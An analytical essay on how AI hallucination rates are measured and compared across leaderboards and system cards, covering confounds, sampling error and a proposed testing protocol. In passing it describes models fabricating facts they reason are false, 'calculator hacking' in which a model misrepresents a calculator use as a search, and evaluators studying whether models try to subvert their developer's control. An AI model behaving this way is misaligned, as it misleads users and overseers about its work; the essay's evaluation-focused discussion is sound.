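Vectara's leaderboard measures a different kind of hallucination. Vectara prompts each model to summarize articles using only the information in them, and its own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the published response-level rate is the share of summaries that fail. A summary can fail for including a true statement that the article doesn't support.

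In late 2025, Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some of them much longer and about half of them complex. It said the best models had bunched together at the top of the old ranking. The company retested many of the same models and found rates "much higher than before", though its announcement doesn't compare the old and new figures directly. On the old articles, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7%, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. On the new ones, the best rate for any model was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. If Vectara retested Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model's rate must have risen to at least 3.3%, almost five times the old figure.

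Longer summaries could account for some of the increase, since they usually raise a response-level rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash's summaries averaged about 65 words on the old set. The new prompt allows summaries of up to 20% of an article's length, or 1,000 words for a 5,000-word article. Vectara found higher rates for longer articles, but those articles may also be harder to summarize accurately.

Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports a separate "answer rate". Its chart of the top 25 models includes only those that summarized at least 95% of the articles, which limits the distortion from refusals but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 10 of 100 articles. If it refuses five of those ten, it hallucinates in five of 95 summaries, so its rate falls from 10% to 5.3% and it still qualifies for the chart.

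The same model can look much better on one leaderboard than on the other. Jackson and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the lowest guess rates, 48%, when AA-Omniscience launched. On Vectara's new articles, its hallucination rate was over 10%, as was that of GPT-5 and several other reasoning models. A model may be good at recognizing gaps in its own knowledge and still add unsupported details to a summary.

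Vectara sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it recommends both at the end of the announcement. It therefore has a commercial interest in a harder test, because higher hallucination rates make these products seem more useful. But it has no obvious reason to favor one developer's model over another's, so this incentive is a bigger concern for the absolute rates than for the ranking.

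### Which confounds remain

Outside testing is most useful because it removes a developer's control over the questions, the rate and the baseline. It also reduces differences in settings. Artificial Analysis gives all models the same prompts and applies common rules for randomness and answer length, with some adjustments for individual models. Effort levels still aren't equivalent, because the top setting is "high" for Google's models and "max" for OpenAI's. The September leaderboard also lists Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a "fallback", so some of the answers credited to Fable 5 may come from the weaker model when Anthropic's safeguards divert a request.

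Artificial Analysis's independence from developers also has limits. It tested Carbon and Argon while Google was offering them only to selected users, so it depended on early access. In November it also launched a benchmark with Google DeepMind. Neither fact shows that its results are biased.

Test questions could still leak into training data, although Jackson and colleagues published only 10% of the original questions to limit this. Developers have an incentive to train on material like the test because the guess rate makes up 5% of the Intelligence Index. Cutting the guess rate from 60% to 10% adds 2.5 points to the index, more than the one-point gap between first and second place in late October. Version 1.1 drops the published questions, which helps, but Artificial Analysis has released a new public sample. Vectara's test is less vulnerable because its articles aren't public and a model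 can't pass by memorizing an answer.

Grader error also remains, and Artificial Analysis has replaced its grader twice. It began with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives, including GPT-5. When Google withdrew Gemini 2.5 Flash, Artificial Analysis switched to Gemini 3 Flash, and in August 2026 it switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The apparent rise in guess rate from GPT-5.5's 86% in April to GPT-5.6 Sol's 92% in September therefore spans a change of grader. For a model that misses 43% of 6,000 questions, six points is about 155 answers, so a grader that reads hedged replies slightly more strictly could account for the whole difference.

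## Which confounds matter most

Some confounds can multiply one model's hallucination rate but barely affect a comparison between two models on the same test. Others can create or erase a gap between two models even when the questions and grader are the same for both. The table below therefore gives, where documented, the largest change in one model's rate and the largest change in the reduction from one model to another.

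| Confound | One model | One pair of models | Usual direction | Does re-running the older model remove it? | Can an outsider detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | GPT-4o: 30% on PersonQA, 1.5% on summaries | GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Luna: over 60% on high-stakes prompts, roughly 30% on others | Either | Removes a mismatch, but the gap still depends on the set | If the set is public |
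| Web access | o3 on PersonQA: 33% without, 2.4% with | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2: 6% without, 30% with | Lowers rates | Yes, if both models have the same access | Usually, from the card |
| Choice of rate | GPT-5.2: 0.8% of claims, 5.8% of responses | o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini: 29% by attempts, 66% by guess rate | Either | No | If the card gives the full breakdown |
| Benchmark version | Claude Opus 4.6, false premises: under 4% failures, then 24% | GPT-4o to GPT-5 on SimpleQA: F1 gain of 12.1 or 17.4 points | Harder questions raise rates; corrected answers lower them | Yes | If the developer names the version |
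| Prompt wording | GPT-5-mini: 20.8% with a plain question, 76.7% when told to guess | o4-mini to GPT-5-mini: 73% or 3% | Plain wording favors the more cautious model | No | On public tests |
| Grader | No clean measurement | No clean measurement | Either | Only if it errs equally often on both models | Rarely |
| Reasoning effort | No measurement | No figure, though OpenAI reports larger gains for Astra at low effort | Unclear | Only if effort is comparable | Sometimes, from the card |
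| Selection on past failures | No measurement | No clean measurement | Favors the new model | Partly | If the developer discloses it |
| Contamination | Through search, under 0.1 points on SimpleQA; through training, no measurement | No measurement | Favors the newer model | No | Rarely |

Some of these figures mix two confounds. The GPT-4o rates come from *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025), a reposted press report that puts PersonQA results alongside a leaderboard based on summaries of about 1,000 public documents, so both the tasks and the graders differ. In the GPT-5 card, GPT-4o's share of false claims varied about sixfold between question sets, even with the same grader and the same rate definition. The o3 figures come from two cards. Within a single card, web access cut o3's error rate on biographies about fourfold.

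### Two rankings

Developers usually advertise percentage reductions, so confounds are better compared by ratios than by percentage points. The ranking below uses the change in one model's rate when the figures come from two cards, and the change in the reported reduction when both models appear in one card.

| Rank | Figures from two cards | Two models in one card |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question set (20-fold) | Prompt wording (73% or 3%) |
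| 2 | Web access (14-fold) | Choice of rate (66% or 29%) |
| 3 | Choice of rate (7-fold) | Question set (over 60% or roughly 30%) |
| 4 | Benchmark version (at least 6-fold) | Web access (30% or 6%) |
| 5 | Prompt wording (nearly 4-fold) | Benchmark version (12.1 or 17.4 points of F1) |
| Unranked | Grader, reasoning effort, selection, contamination through training | The same four |

Prompt wording moves from fifth place to first because it can affect one model far more than the other. Web access moves down because both models in a card usually have it or both lack it. The second and third confounds in the right-hand column could easily swap places. In the GPT-5 card, the reduction in hallucination rate from o3 ranged from 13% on SimpleQA to 85% on biographies, but the two tests also use different rates.

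The left-hand order is for readers who compare headline figures. More careful readers can compare results that use the same rate and the same web access, because most cards state both. Changes to a private question set or to the grader are much harder to notice, so they probably cause these readers more trouble.

The unranked confounds could be larger than any of the ranked ones. No developer has published two graders' verdicts on the same answers. When OpenAI restated its claim-level rate for gpt-5-thinking, the rate fell fourfold, but the prompts may have changed too. Amatya and colleagues found a shift of about 20 points when they checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of search results, so the effect of grading can be large. In the earlier worked example, selection could produce a 64% reduction between equally good models, although OpenAI's August results suggest it added little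 for Luna and Sol.

Contamination is hard to measure because developers keep their training data secret. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives OpenAI zero for outside access to its training data and zero for describing the data well enough to replicate. OpenAI's account of how it processes data for o3 and o4-mini mentions only "rigorous filtering" and also scores zero. The center's example of a full answer includes removing overlap between training and test data. OpenAI may well remove such overlap, but outsiders can't confirm it.

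### The defence of comparisons within one card

Developers have a reasonable reply to much of this list:

1. The developer ran the older model again for the new card.
2. Both models answered the same questions.
3. The same grader judged both.
4. The difference between their rates therefore belongs to the models.

OpenAI used this reasoning in July 2026, when it forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior by having the model write new replies in past ChatGPT conversations. To remove confounds in its own procedure, OpenAI compared Sol's simulated results with simulated rather than real results for GPT-5.5. This precaution was sensible, because when OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the rates of various kinds of misbehavior differed from the real rates by a median factor of 1.5. The model was the same, so the difference came from the procedure and from chance.

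Developers probably rerun the older model for most hallucination tests, because a new prompt set requires new answers. But OpenAI seems to have copied GPT-5.5's HealthBench results from one system card to the next, as it apparently did with older models' scores on harmful requests. The HealthBench results are identical in the April, July and September cards, including the average answer length of 3,818 characters on the version for clinicians.

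The comparison also depends on which version of the older model the developer tested. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 16.1% of messages from the original GPT-5.5 Instant were unsafe, compared with 14.8% for the May update and 3.3% for the June update. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.9%, which is almost 40% lower than the original's rate but three times the June update's. OpenAI used the June update as its baseline here and reported the deterioration, but in the hallucination section of the same document it calls the baseline only "GPT-5.5 Instant". Such ambiguity may become more common, since OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two updates covering GPT-6 Luna in October 2026 alone.

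**The questions were the same.** There is little reason to doubt this, but identical questions can still favor one model if the answers leaked or because of how the developer chose the questions, as with Anthropic's missing-tool prompts.

Using the same grader makes two models' hallucination rates comparable only if the grader makes errors equally often on both models' answers. None of the hallucination sections in OpenAI's cards reports the grader's error rates separately for each model, although Fiedler found that these rates can differ widely and OpenAI suspected uneven false alarms in one of its April tests.

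The argument also depends on a usually unstated premise that the models were tested under comparable settings. When OpenAI corrected its misconfigured HealthBench tests of GPT-6 Astra, it changed only Astra's scores, so the table had probably compared models under different configurations for the previous 19 days. In the GPT-5.2 comparison, the difference in reasoning effort was deliberate.

If the other premises hold and the gap is too large for chance, the difference belongs to the models, but it may not be the difference readers have in mind. A model can make fewer errors because it knows more, declines more often or writes shorter answers. The August version of Sol is an example of how length could matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that its error rates fell by roughly 60%, while van Weelie (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, reports 68% fewer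 responses with an error. On HealthBench, Sol's answers were 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. If its claims were 60% less likely to be false and each answer had 21% fewer claims, the number of false claims per answer would fall by about 68%. The match may be a coincidence, since HealthBench uses different prompts, but shorter answers could account for the extra eight points.

OpenAI corrects its health scores for answer length. It ran several models at different levels of verbosity and used the results to estimate how much extra text raises a score. On HealthBench, GPT-5.1 scores higher than GPT-5.2 before the correction (64.2 to 60.7) and lower after it (50.9 to 56.8). OpenAI describes no such correction for hallucination rates, where longer answers usually hurt a model's results.

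Comparing models within one card therefore controls well for changes of benchmark version, rate or grader between cards. It controls less well for prompt wording, selection and contamination, which can affect one model more than the other. A within-card result supports the claim that the new model made fewer errors on these questions, with this wording and these settings. Extending that claim to other uses requires further evidence.

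### Which tests developers publish

A sound comparison can still mislead if the developer publishes only its most favorable results. Outsiders can't see which tests a developer ran and left out, but they can see that the published tests have changed often.

| Developer and test | Where it appears | Later cards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, PersonQA | December 2024 to August 2025 | Absent from the GPT-5 card and later hallucination sections |
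| OpenAI, SimpleQA | December 2024 to October 2025 | Absent from the GPT-5.2 card onward |
| OpenAI, LongFact and FActScore | August 2025 | Absent from the GPT-5.2 card onward |
| OpenAI, ordinary ChatGPT prompts | August and December 2025 | User-flagged conversations in April 2026 |
| OpenAI, factuality-heavy and high-stakes prompts | May and August 2026 | Absent from the Astra card's hallucination section in September |
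| Anthropic, 100Q-Hard and SimpleQA Verified | November 2025 to April 2026 | Only AA-Omniscience for factual recall in the Mythos 5.1 card |
| Google, SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified | June and November 2025 | Neither in the results tables for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash |

OpenAI probably wasn't simply hiding bad results when it dropped these measures, because it also dropped some that made its models look good. LongFact and FActScore, which gave the most flattering results in the GPT-5 card, were both dropped. In July, OpenAI also dropped the claim-level rate for flagged conversations, although in April that rate had made GPT-5.5 look much better than the response-level rate did. Some of the other omissions do look convenient. PersonQA produced the bad headlines about o3, and SimpleQA gave the smallest improvement in the GPT-5 card. SimpleQA hadn't become too easy either, since gpt-5-thinking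 still got 40% of its questions wrong.

OpenAI retired two prompt-injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores, and it removed two image tests because other evaluations covered the same harms. But in the hallucination section of the GPT-5.2 card, it gives no reason for dropping SimpleQA, LongFact and FActScore.

Less favorable evidence sometimes appears outside a card's hallucination section. In April, OpenAI put the signs that GPT-5.5 fabricated more facts in the alignment section. The July card has a similar split. OpenAI reported slightly fewer errors for GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations, but its simulation of ordinary traffic apparently showed more fabricated facts. OpenAI gave that increase little weight because the overall rate was very low and the grader for that category was imprecise. Those are fair reasons for caution, but someone who reads only the hallucination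 section would miss the conflict.

Missing results can also hide improvements. Google left SimpleQA out of its results table for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Artificial Analysis found that the model's guess rate was 38 points lower than its predecessor's.

### How much of a difference could be chance

Chance variation increases the effect of selective reporting. Suppose an old model and a new one both have a true error rate of 5%. The developer runs five independent tests, each with 500 prompts per model, and publishes only the one that shows the largest improvement. On average, the error rate in that test will appear to fall by about 1.6 percentage points, or roughly a third.

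Even results from a single test can be misleading when errors are rare. The table gives the 95% margin, in percentage points, for the difference in measured error rates between two equally good models that answer separate random samples of prompts.

| True error rate | 500 prompts per model | 2,000 prompts per model | 4,000 prompts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | ±1.2 | ±0.6 | ±0.4 |
| 5% | ±2.7 | ±1.4 | ±1.0 |
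| 40% | ±6.1 | ±3.0 | ±2.1 |

With 500 prompts, a fall from 6.3% to 3.7% would be within the margin of error, although a developer could describe it as a 41% reduction. Giving both models the same prompts narrows the margin, by about a quarter if half of each model's errors fall on prompts where the other also errs.

Claim-level rates can look more precise than they are. If a test has 1,000 answers and 7.5 claims per answer, treating the 7,500 claims as independent gives a margin of error of about half a point around a rate of 4.5%. But a model that misunderstands a question may get several claims wrong at once, so the claims carry less information than 7,500 independent ones would. Clustered standard errors allow for this by treating related results as a group. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, cites a 2024 paper by Miller in which clustered standard errors could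 be more than three times as large as the usual ones. That figure concerns repeated answers to the same question, but claims within one answer raise the same problem. Tripling the margin here would bring it to about 1.4 points.

Comparing many models or categories adds false alarms. When *evalci* reanalyzed a public comparison of several models and corrected for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models weren't statistically significant. OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold in its July forecasts without such a correction. With 20 categories and no real change in any of them, that threshold would flag about two by chance.

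The text of OpenAI's August document gives no number of prompts and no intervals for its three hallucination prompt sets, although OpenAI has reported such figures for other tests. The same document gives the number of questions in several biology tests, such as 350 on virology and 108 on laboratory protocols. The Astra card gives 95% intervals for resistance to jailbreaks, and the GPT-5.2 card describes intervals for capability tests. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI warns that its method can make intervals too narrow when success rates are close to 0% or 100%, as many claim-level hallucination rates are. OpenAI calls Sol's improvement on the hallucination prompts "statistically significant" without naming the statistical test it used, and doesn't apply the phrase to Luna's. Anthropic discloses somewhat more, including the number of prompts in one missing-input test (500) and a margin of error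 for Mythos 5.1's net score.

The largest reported reductions are too big for chance to explain on any test of reasonable size. These include the 78% fall in responses with a major error from o3 to gpt-5-thinking and the roughly 60% fall for Sol. But chance could explain the 3% fall from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. If 40% of GPT-5.4's responses contained an error, a 3% reduction would be only 1.2 points, which is within the margin of sampling error even with separate samples of 4,000 prompts per model.

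## What a clean comparison would require

None of the cards discussed so far controls for all of these confounds at once, but a developer could do so with existing methods. The full procedure has eight steps:

1. Archive every released model with its system prompt, its tool settings and the software that runs it, and keep its answers to each test.
2. Run both the old and the new model on both the old and the new test.
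3. Give both models the same prompt wording, web access and reasoning effort. Then change each setting once to see whether the difference between the models holds.
4. Have two graders from different developers judge every answer without knowing which model wrote it, and have people check a random sample.
5. Publish the numbers of right, wrong and abstained answers, the average number of claims in a long answer, and the result for each question. The questions themselves can stay private.
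6. Compare the models' errors when both answer the same share of the questions.
7. Combine unchanged private questions with newly written ones, and draw user prompts from conversations with both models.
8. Decide before testing how many questions to use and which results to publish.

### Four results instead of two

A reader who compares two model cards usually has results only for the old model on the old test and the new model on the new test. Because both the model and the test changed, the reader can't tell how much each change contributed to the difference. A clean comparison would also run the old model on the new test and the new model on the old test.

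| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 6% |
| New model | 10% | 5% |

The two cards would show the error rate falling from 12% to 5%, a 58% reduction. But the new model makes only a sixth fewer errors than the old one on either test, while the new test halves both models' error rates. Multiplying these two effects gives the overall ratio (10/12 × 5/10 = 5/12), and most of the reduction comes from the change of test.

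Switching to the corrected SimpleQA lowered GPT-4o's F1 score and raised GPT-5's, so readers can't adjust for the change of test by subtracting a single amount. When a change of test affects models differently, a developer should report the newer model's gain on each version of the test.

If a newer model improves only on an old public test, the gain may come from leaked answers. If it improves only on the new test, the questions may have been chosen because the old model failed them.

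The choice of units can determine whether the two gains agree. In the invented example, the relative improvement is a sixth on both tests, but the absolute improvement is two percentage points on one and one point on the other. A developer who chooses between ratios and points after seeing the results can pick the more flattering one.

Developers also often change more than one part of a test. If they save the old model's answers, they can mark them with a new grader without rerunning the model. Between August and December 2025, gpt-5-thinking's claim-level hallucination rate fell fourfold. OpenAI could have separated the effect of the grader from that of new prompts or an updated model by running its August grader on the December answers.

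### Settings and graders

Suppose a comparison varies prompt wording, web access and reasoning effort, with two options for each. Changing one setting at a time takes four runs per model, including the baseline, while testing every combination takes eight. Only the full eight runs could show, for example, that extra reasoning helps only when search is on. Four runs would still detect the largest effects in this reference. A single extra run with an instruction to guess was enough to show that the gap between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini nearly disappears.

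Reasoning effort is the hardest setting to match, since labels such as "high" aren't equivalent across models. A tester can plot each model's error rate against the number of tokens it used and compare the curves at the same token count. If the models have web access, the tester should run both within the same few days or have them search the same stored pages, since live pages change.

Using two graders reduces the risk that a grader shares the tested model's mistakes. If both find about the same percentage reduction in hallucinations, the result probably doesn't depend on the choice of grader. Both may still make some of the same errors, so people need to check a sample.

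A simple random sample is an inefficient way to check a grader when the model makes few errors. If the grader marks 500 of a model's 10,000 claims as false, a random sample of 600 claims would contain only about 30 of them. It is better to draw 300 at random from the claims marked false and 300 from the rest, then weight the results by the size of each group.

If a grader rejects 5% of a model's claims and people agree that 80% of those are false, the rejected claims contribute 4 points to the error rate. If people also find 3 false claims in a sample of 300 that the grader accepted, that adds about 1 point, for a total of 5%. But finding 3 in 300 is compatible with a rate from 0.2% to 2.9% among accepted claims, so the model's true error rate could be from roughly 4% to 7%. Human reviewers should therefore spend most of their effort on claims that the grader accepted, with a separate sample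 for each model.

### Error at equal answering rates

A model that declines more questions will usually make fewer errors, regardless of how much it knows. To remove this effect, a tester can require both models to answer every question and give a confidence from 0 to 100. The tester then counts only the answers above a confidence cut-off and lowers the cut-off step by step. Plotting the error rate against the share of answers counted at each step gives a risk–coverage curve for each model.

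The invented figures below are error shares of attempts.

| Share of questions answered | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14% | 8% |
| 50% | 26% | 18% |
| 75% | 36% | 30% |
| 100% | 45% | 44% |

Suppose that in ordinary use the old model answers every question, while the new one answers only the half it is most confident about. The old model is then wrong on 45% of all questions and the new one on 9% (18% of half the questions). The developer could truthfully report an 80% reduction in wrong answers.

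If the old model also gave only the half of its answers it was most confident in, it would be wrong on 13% of all questions. Declining more often therefore accounts for 32 of the 36 points. The other 4 come from the new model being better at recognizing which questions it can answer. When both models answer every question, their error rates are almost the same, so the new model hardly knows more than the old one.

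The ordinary comparison is still needed because people use a model at its default level of caution. The curve also shows which kind of improvement the developer has made.

The method depends on how well a model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy when the tester forces it to answer. A tester can also draw the curve without stated confidence, either by asking each question several times and measuring how often the answers agree, or by telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues propose, and varying that penalty.

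For long answers, a tester would compare the models at the same number of claims rather than the same share of questions answered. The tester could ask both models for exactly ten facts about each person, then for twenty, and compare the number of false claims each time. Neither model could then lower its error rate by leaving out doubtful claims.

### How many questions

Telling a 5% error rate from a 4% one takes more questions than many developers use. If the two models answer separate random samples, the number needed for each model is approximately:

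*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true error rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4% would take about 6,700 questions per model, and a fall from 5% to 4.5% would take about 28,000.

Giving both models the same questions can reduce these numbers considerably. Suppose both models are wrong on 3% of the questions, only the old one on a further 2%, and only the new one on another 1%. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong provide no evidence about which is better. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, therefore uses only the 3% that exactly one model gets wrong, and checks whether a coin toss for each question could plausibly have split them so unevenly.

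In this example, about 2,350 questions are enough, roughly a third as many as an unpaired test would need. The tester would expect only the old model to fail on about 47 of them and only the new model to fail on about 24. Pairing would barely reduce the number of questions needed if the two models' errors were independent.

Outsiders can run a paired test only if the developer publishes results for each question. Totals of 5% and 4% don't show how many questions both models got wrong, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the difference is significant. A file marking each model's answer to each numbered question as "right", "wrong" or "abstained" would provide enough information without revealing the questions. For long answers, the file should group claims by answer, so that outsiders can calculate clustered standard errors.

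### Linking tests through shared questions

Exam boards have a similar problem. They need new questions each year, since candidates could memorize old ones, but they also want this year's scores to mean the same as last year's. If scores rise, either the candidates know more or the exam was easier. A common solution is to include some of last year's questions in the new exam. If this year's candidates do no better on those, the rise probably comes from easier new questions.

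In the simplest mathematical version, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(chance right / chance wrong) = ability − difficulty

It follows that one candidate's odds of being wrong are the same multiple of another's on every question. This lets a tester estimate how an old model would have done on questions it never saw.

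Suppose an old card reports that a model was wrong on 20% of questions, and a new card reports 15% for its successor on a mostly new test. The tests share some questions, on which the old model was wrong 20% of the time and the new one 10%. The odds of an error on these questions are 0.25 (20 to 80) for the old model and 0.11 (10 to 90) for the new one, a ratio of 2.25. On the new test as a whole, the new model's odds are 0.18 (15 to 85). If the same ratio applies there, the old model's odds would be about 0.40, or an error rate of 28%. The cards show a fall from 20% to 15%, but the estimated fall on the new test is from 28% to 15%, so a change of test can hide progress as well as exaggerate it.

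This shortcut treats all questions in a group as equally hard, whereas the full method estimates each one's difficulty. The shortcut also needs many shared questions. With 200, the old model's estimated rate would range from about 18% to 41% by chance alone, and with 2,000 the range narrows to about 25% to 32%.

Language models don't always fit a single scale of ability. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than o4-mini on the original SimpleQA but lower on the corrected version. The Rasch model would not predict this reversal if the models' abilities stayed the same. Leaks would also distort the link. If the new model was trained on the shared questions, it will look more able than it is, and the tester will overstate its improvement on every other question too. To check for this, the tester can give both models newly written questions. If the new model's advantage is much larger on the shared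 questions, they may have leaked.

Epoch AI used a related method in 2025 for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which jointly estimates models' abilities and the difficulty of whole benchmarks. It links benchmarks through models evaluated on several of them, rather than through questions shared between tests. The index measures general capability, not hallucination, but the same approach could connect hallucination tests run on different models.

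### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has already built part of this procedure, in the simulation behind its July forecasts, where a new model rewrites the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) checked how accurate such forecasts were. A grader counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in a random sample of the rewritten replies, and after release the same grader counted them in real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

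OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 for its forecasts. If a behavior occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The factor of 1.5 in the July system card is a different measure, for GPT-5.5 replayed on its own conversations. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21 and concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

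A median error factor of 1.5 is good for rare behavior but large compared with the changes that developers advertise, because a 30% reduction is a factor of only 1.4. Williams and colleagues found no evidence that their deployment simulation forecasts for GPT-5.4 were better overall than assuming it would behave like GPT-5.2. The forecasts were more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

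Deployment simulation did much better than tests built from past failures. In 13 comparisons where the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least that factor, it predicted the direction correctly 12 times. OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, predicted it correctly only 7 times. Three of its six misses were ties on extremism, where no model in the comparison had failed. OpenAI's hallucination test also consists of past failures. Factual errors might behave differently from disallowed content, but the result is a reason to doubt that progress on flagged conversations predicts progress in ordinary use.

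#### Where the prompts come from

The study also shows why prompts should come from conversations with both models. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations with GPT-5.2 and on its own conversations, and the rates differed by a factor of up to about 2.5. Users ask different things at different times, and the earlier replies in the two sets of conversations come from different models.

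Timing can affect hallucination rates as much as a change of model. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week with a single model than between successive models, although system prompt updates may explain some of the weekly variation.

A new model has few conversations to sample before release, but testing inside the company can supply some. For its July card, OpenAI took coding-agent tasks from its staff's use of both GPT-5.5 and an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, then ran both models on those tasks. For ChatGPT, OpenAI could first compare the models on conversations from the old model, then, a few weeks after launch, repeat the comparison on conversations from the new one.

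Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they used different software to generate the replies. Archiving a model's weights is therefore not enough to reproduce its behavior.

Tools are a further difficulty, because a web search today may not return what it returned in the original conversation. In one set of tests on coding tasks, a second model simulated the tools. When that model had no extra information, a judge mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When it had the original conversation, the code as it stood then, a database of past tool results and read-only access to live services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance. A similar set-up might make tests with web access repeatable.

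#### What it leaves out

The simulation doesn't yet measure ordinary hallucinations. Its closest category, "fabricated facts", covers statements that the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. A wrong date doesn't count if the model treats it as correct in its reasoning.

The forecast for that category also shows the danger of mixing methods. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 127 per 100,000 replies, while GPT-5.2's real rate had been 268. Anyone comparing the two would have expected fabricated facts to fall by more than half, but GPT-5.4's real rate was 322, a fifth higher than GPT-5.2's. Comparing simulated rates for both models, as OpenAI did in July, avoids much of this problem.

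Adding an ordinary factuality grader should take fairly little work. If about 5% of replies contain a major error, a few thousand replies would be enough to measure the rate, whereas behavior that occurs once in 10,000 replies takes hundreds of thousands.

In July, OpenAI couldn't fairly check its April forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its simulation method. Running both the old and new pipelines on the same conversations would have measured the effect of the change. OpenAI said it would prioritize such checks in future cards.

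Williams and colleagues handled a similar change better. They publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, and when they later improved the pipeline, they registered new forecasts before looking at the real rates. They also disclosed an error they found later: they had mistyped the baseline for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, which made their method look better than it was. Registering a new model's hallucination tests in the same way would make it much harder to leave out an unfavorable result without anyone noticing.

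### Who could run it

Only the developer has everything the protocol needs, including the archived models and users' conversations, but it also has an interest in the result. Independent testers such as Artificial Analysis could carry out most of the steps for models that are still available, but they mainly lack realistic user prompts.

Public conversations can partly fill that gap. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that people had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat simulation also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for spotting large changes, but too weak to check a claim of 20% fewer errors.

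Outside assessors working inside the companies could do more. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to employees', and that it had no veto over their reports. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring rather than factual accuracy.

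Transluce's task is the closest to this protocol. Its staff will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI reviewing the scope and quality of the company's internal alignment evaluations, including how well they capture behavior such as deception and manipulation (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The same questions would apply to a hallucination test. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their developer's control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI has agreed that they can publicly explain the limits of their access, which would be just as important for an audit of hallucination rates.

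Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. A claim such as "roughly 60% fewer factual errors" would suit this approach well because other people can repeat the measurement. Assessors could choose a few hundred questions at random instead of repeating the whole test, run the archived models themselves, and have their own people mark the answers.

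Such a check would catch mistakes in published results but not a decision to leave other results out. To catch that, assessors would need access to every test the developer ran. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give them.

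### Practical objections

Developers can keep a model's files after withdrawing it from sale, so retirement mainly prevents outsiders from testing it. Outsiders can prepare by saving the model's answers to a large set of questions while it is still available. New graders can mark those answers later, and questions that also appear in newer tests can link the old results to the new ones.

Old questions also become less useful as models improve or the facts change. A test on which every model scores 98% no longer separates them, but it can still show that a new model has got worse. In its July card, OpenAI wrote that the original HealthBench was approaching a "noise ceiling" and recommended a newer version for measuring progress, but it reported both. When a reference answer is out of date, the tester should correct it and regrade both models' saved answers, or drop the question for both.

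Private questions don't stay private, because an outsider who tests a model over the internet sends every question to the developer's servers. Testers can limit this exposure by dividing the questions into batches and retiring each batch after a few uses. They can also publish a digital fingerprint of the question file in advance, so that once the questions become public, anyone can confirm that they are the original ones.

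This comparison would be a modest amount of work for a large developer. With 3,000 questions in each test, the four combinations of model and test require 12,000 answers. Changing three settings once each on the new test, for both models, adds 18,000. The total, 30,000, is about 2% of the number of conversations in the deployment simulation study. Two graders would then give 60,000 verdicts. If people also check 600 claims from each model at ten minutes per claim, that adds 200 hours. Long answers take more work to check, since each may contain dozens of claims, but a developer could use fewer of them.

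Privacy is harder to reconcile with accuracy. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for someone who uploads a contract and asks ChatGPT to summarize it.

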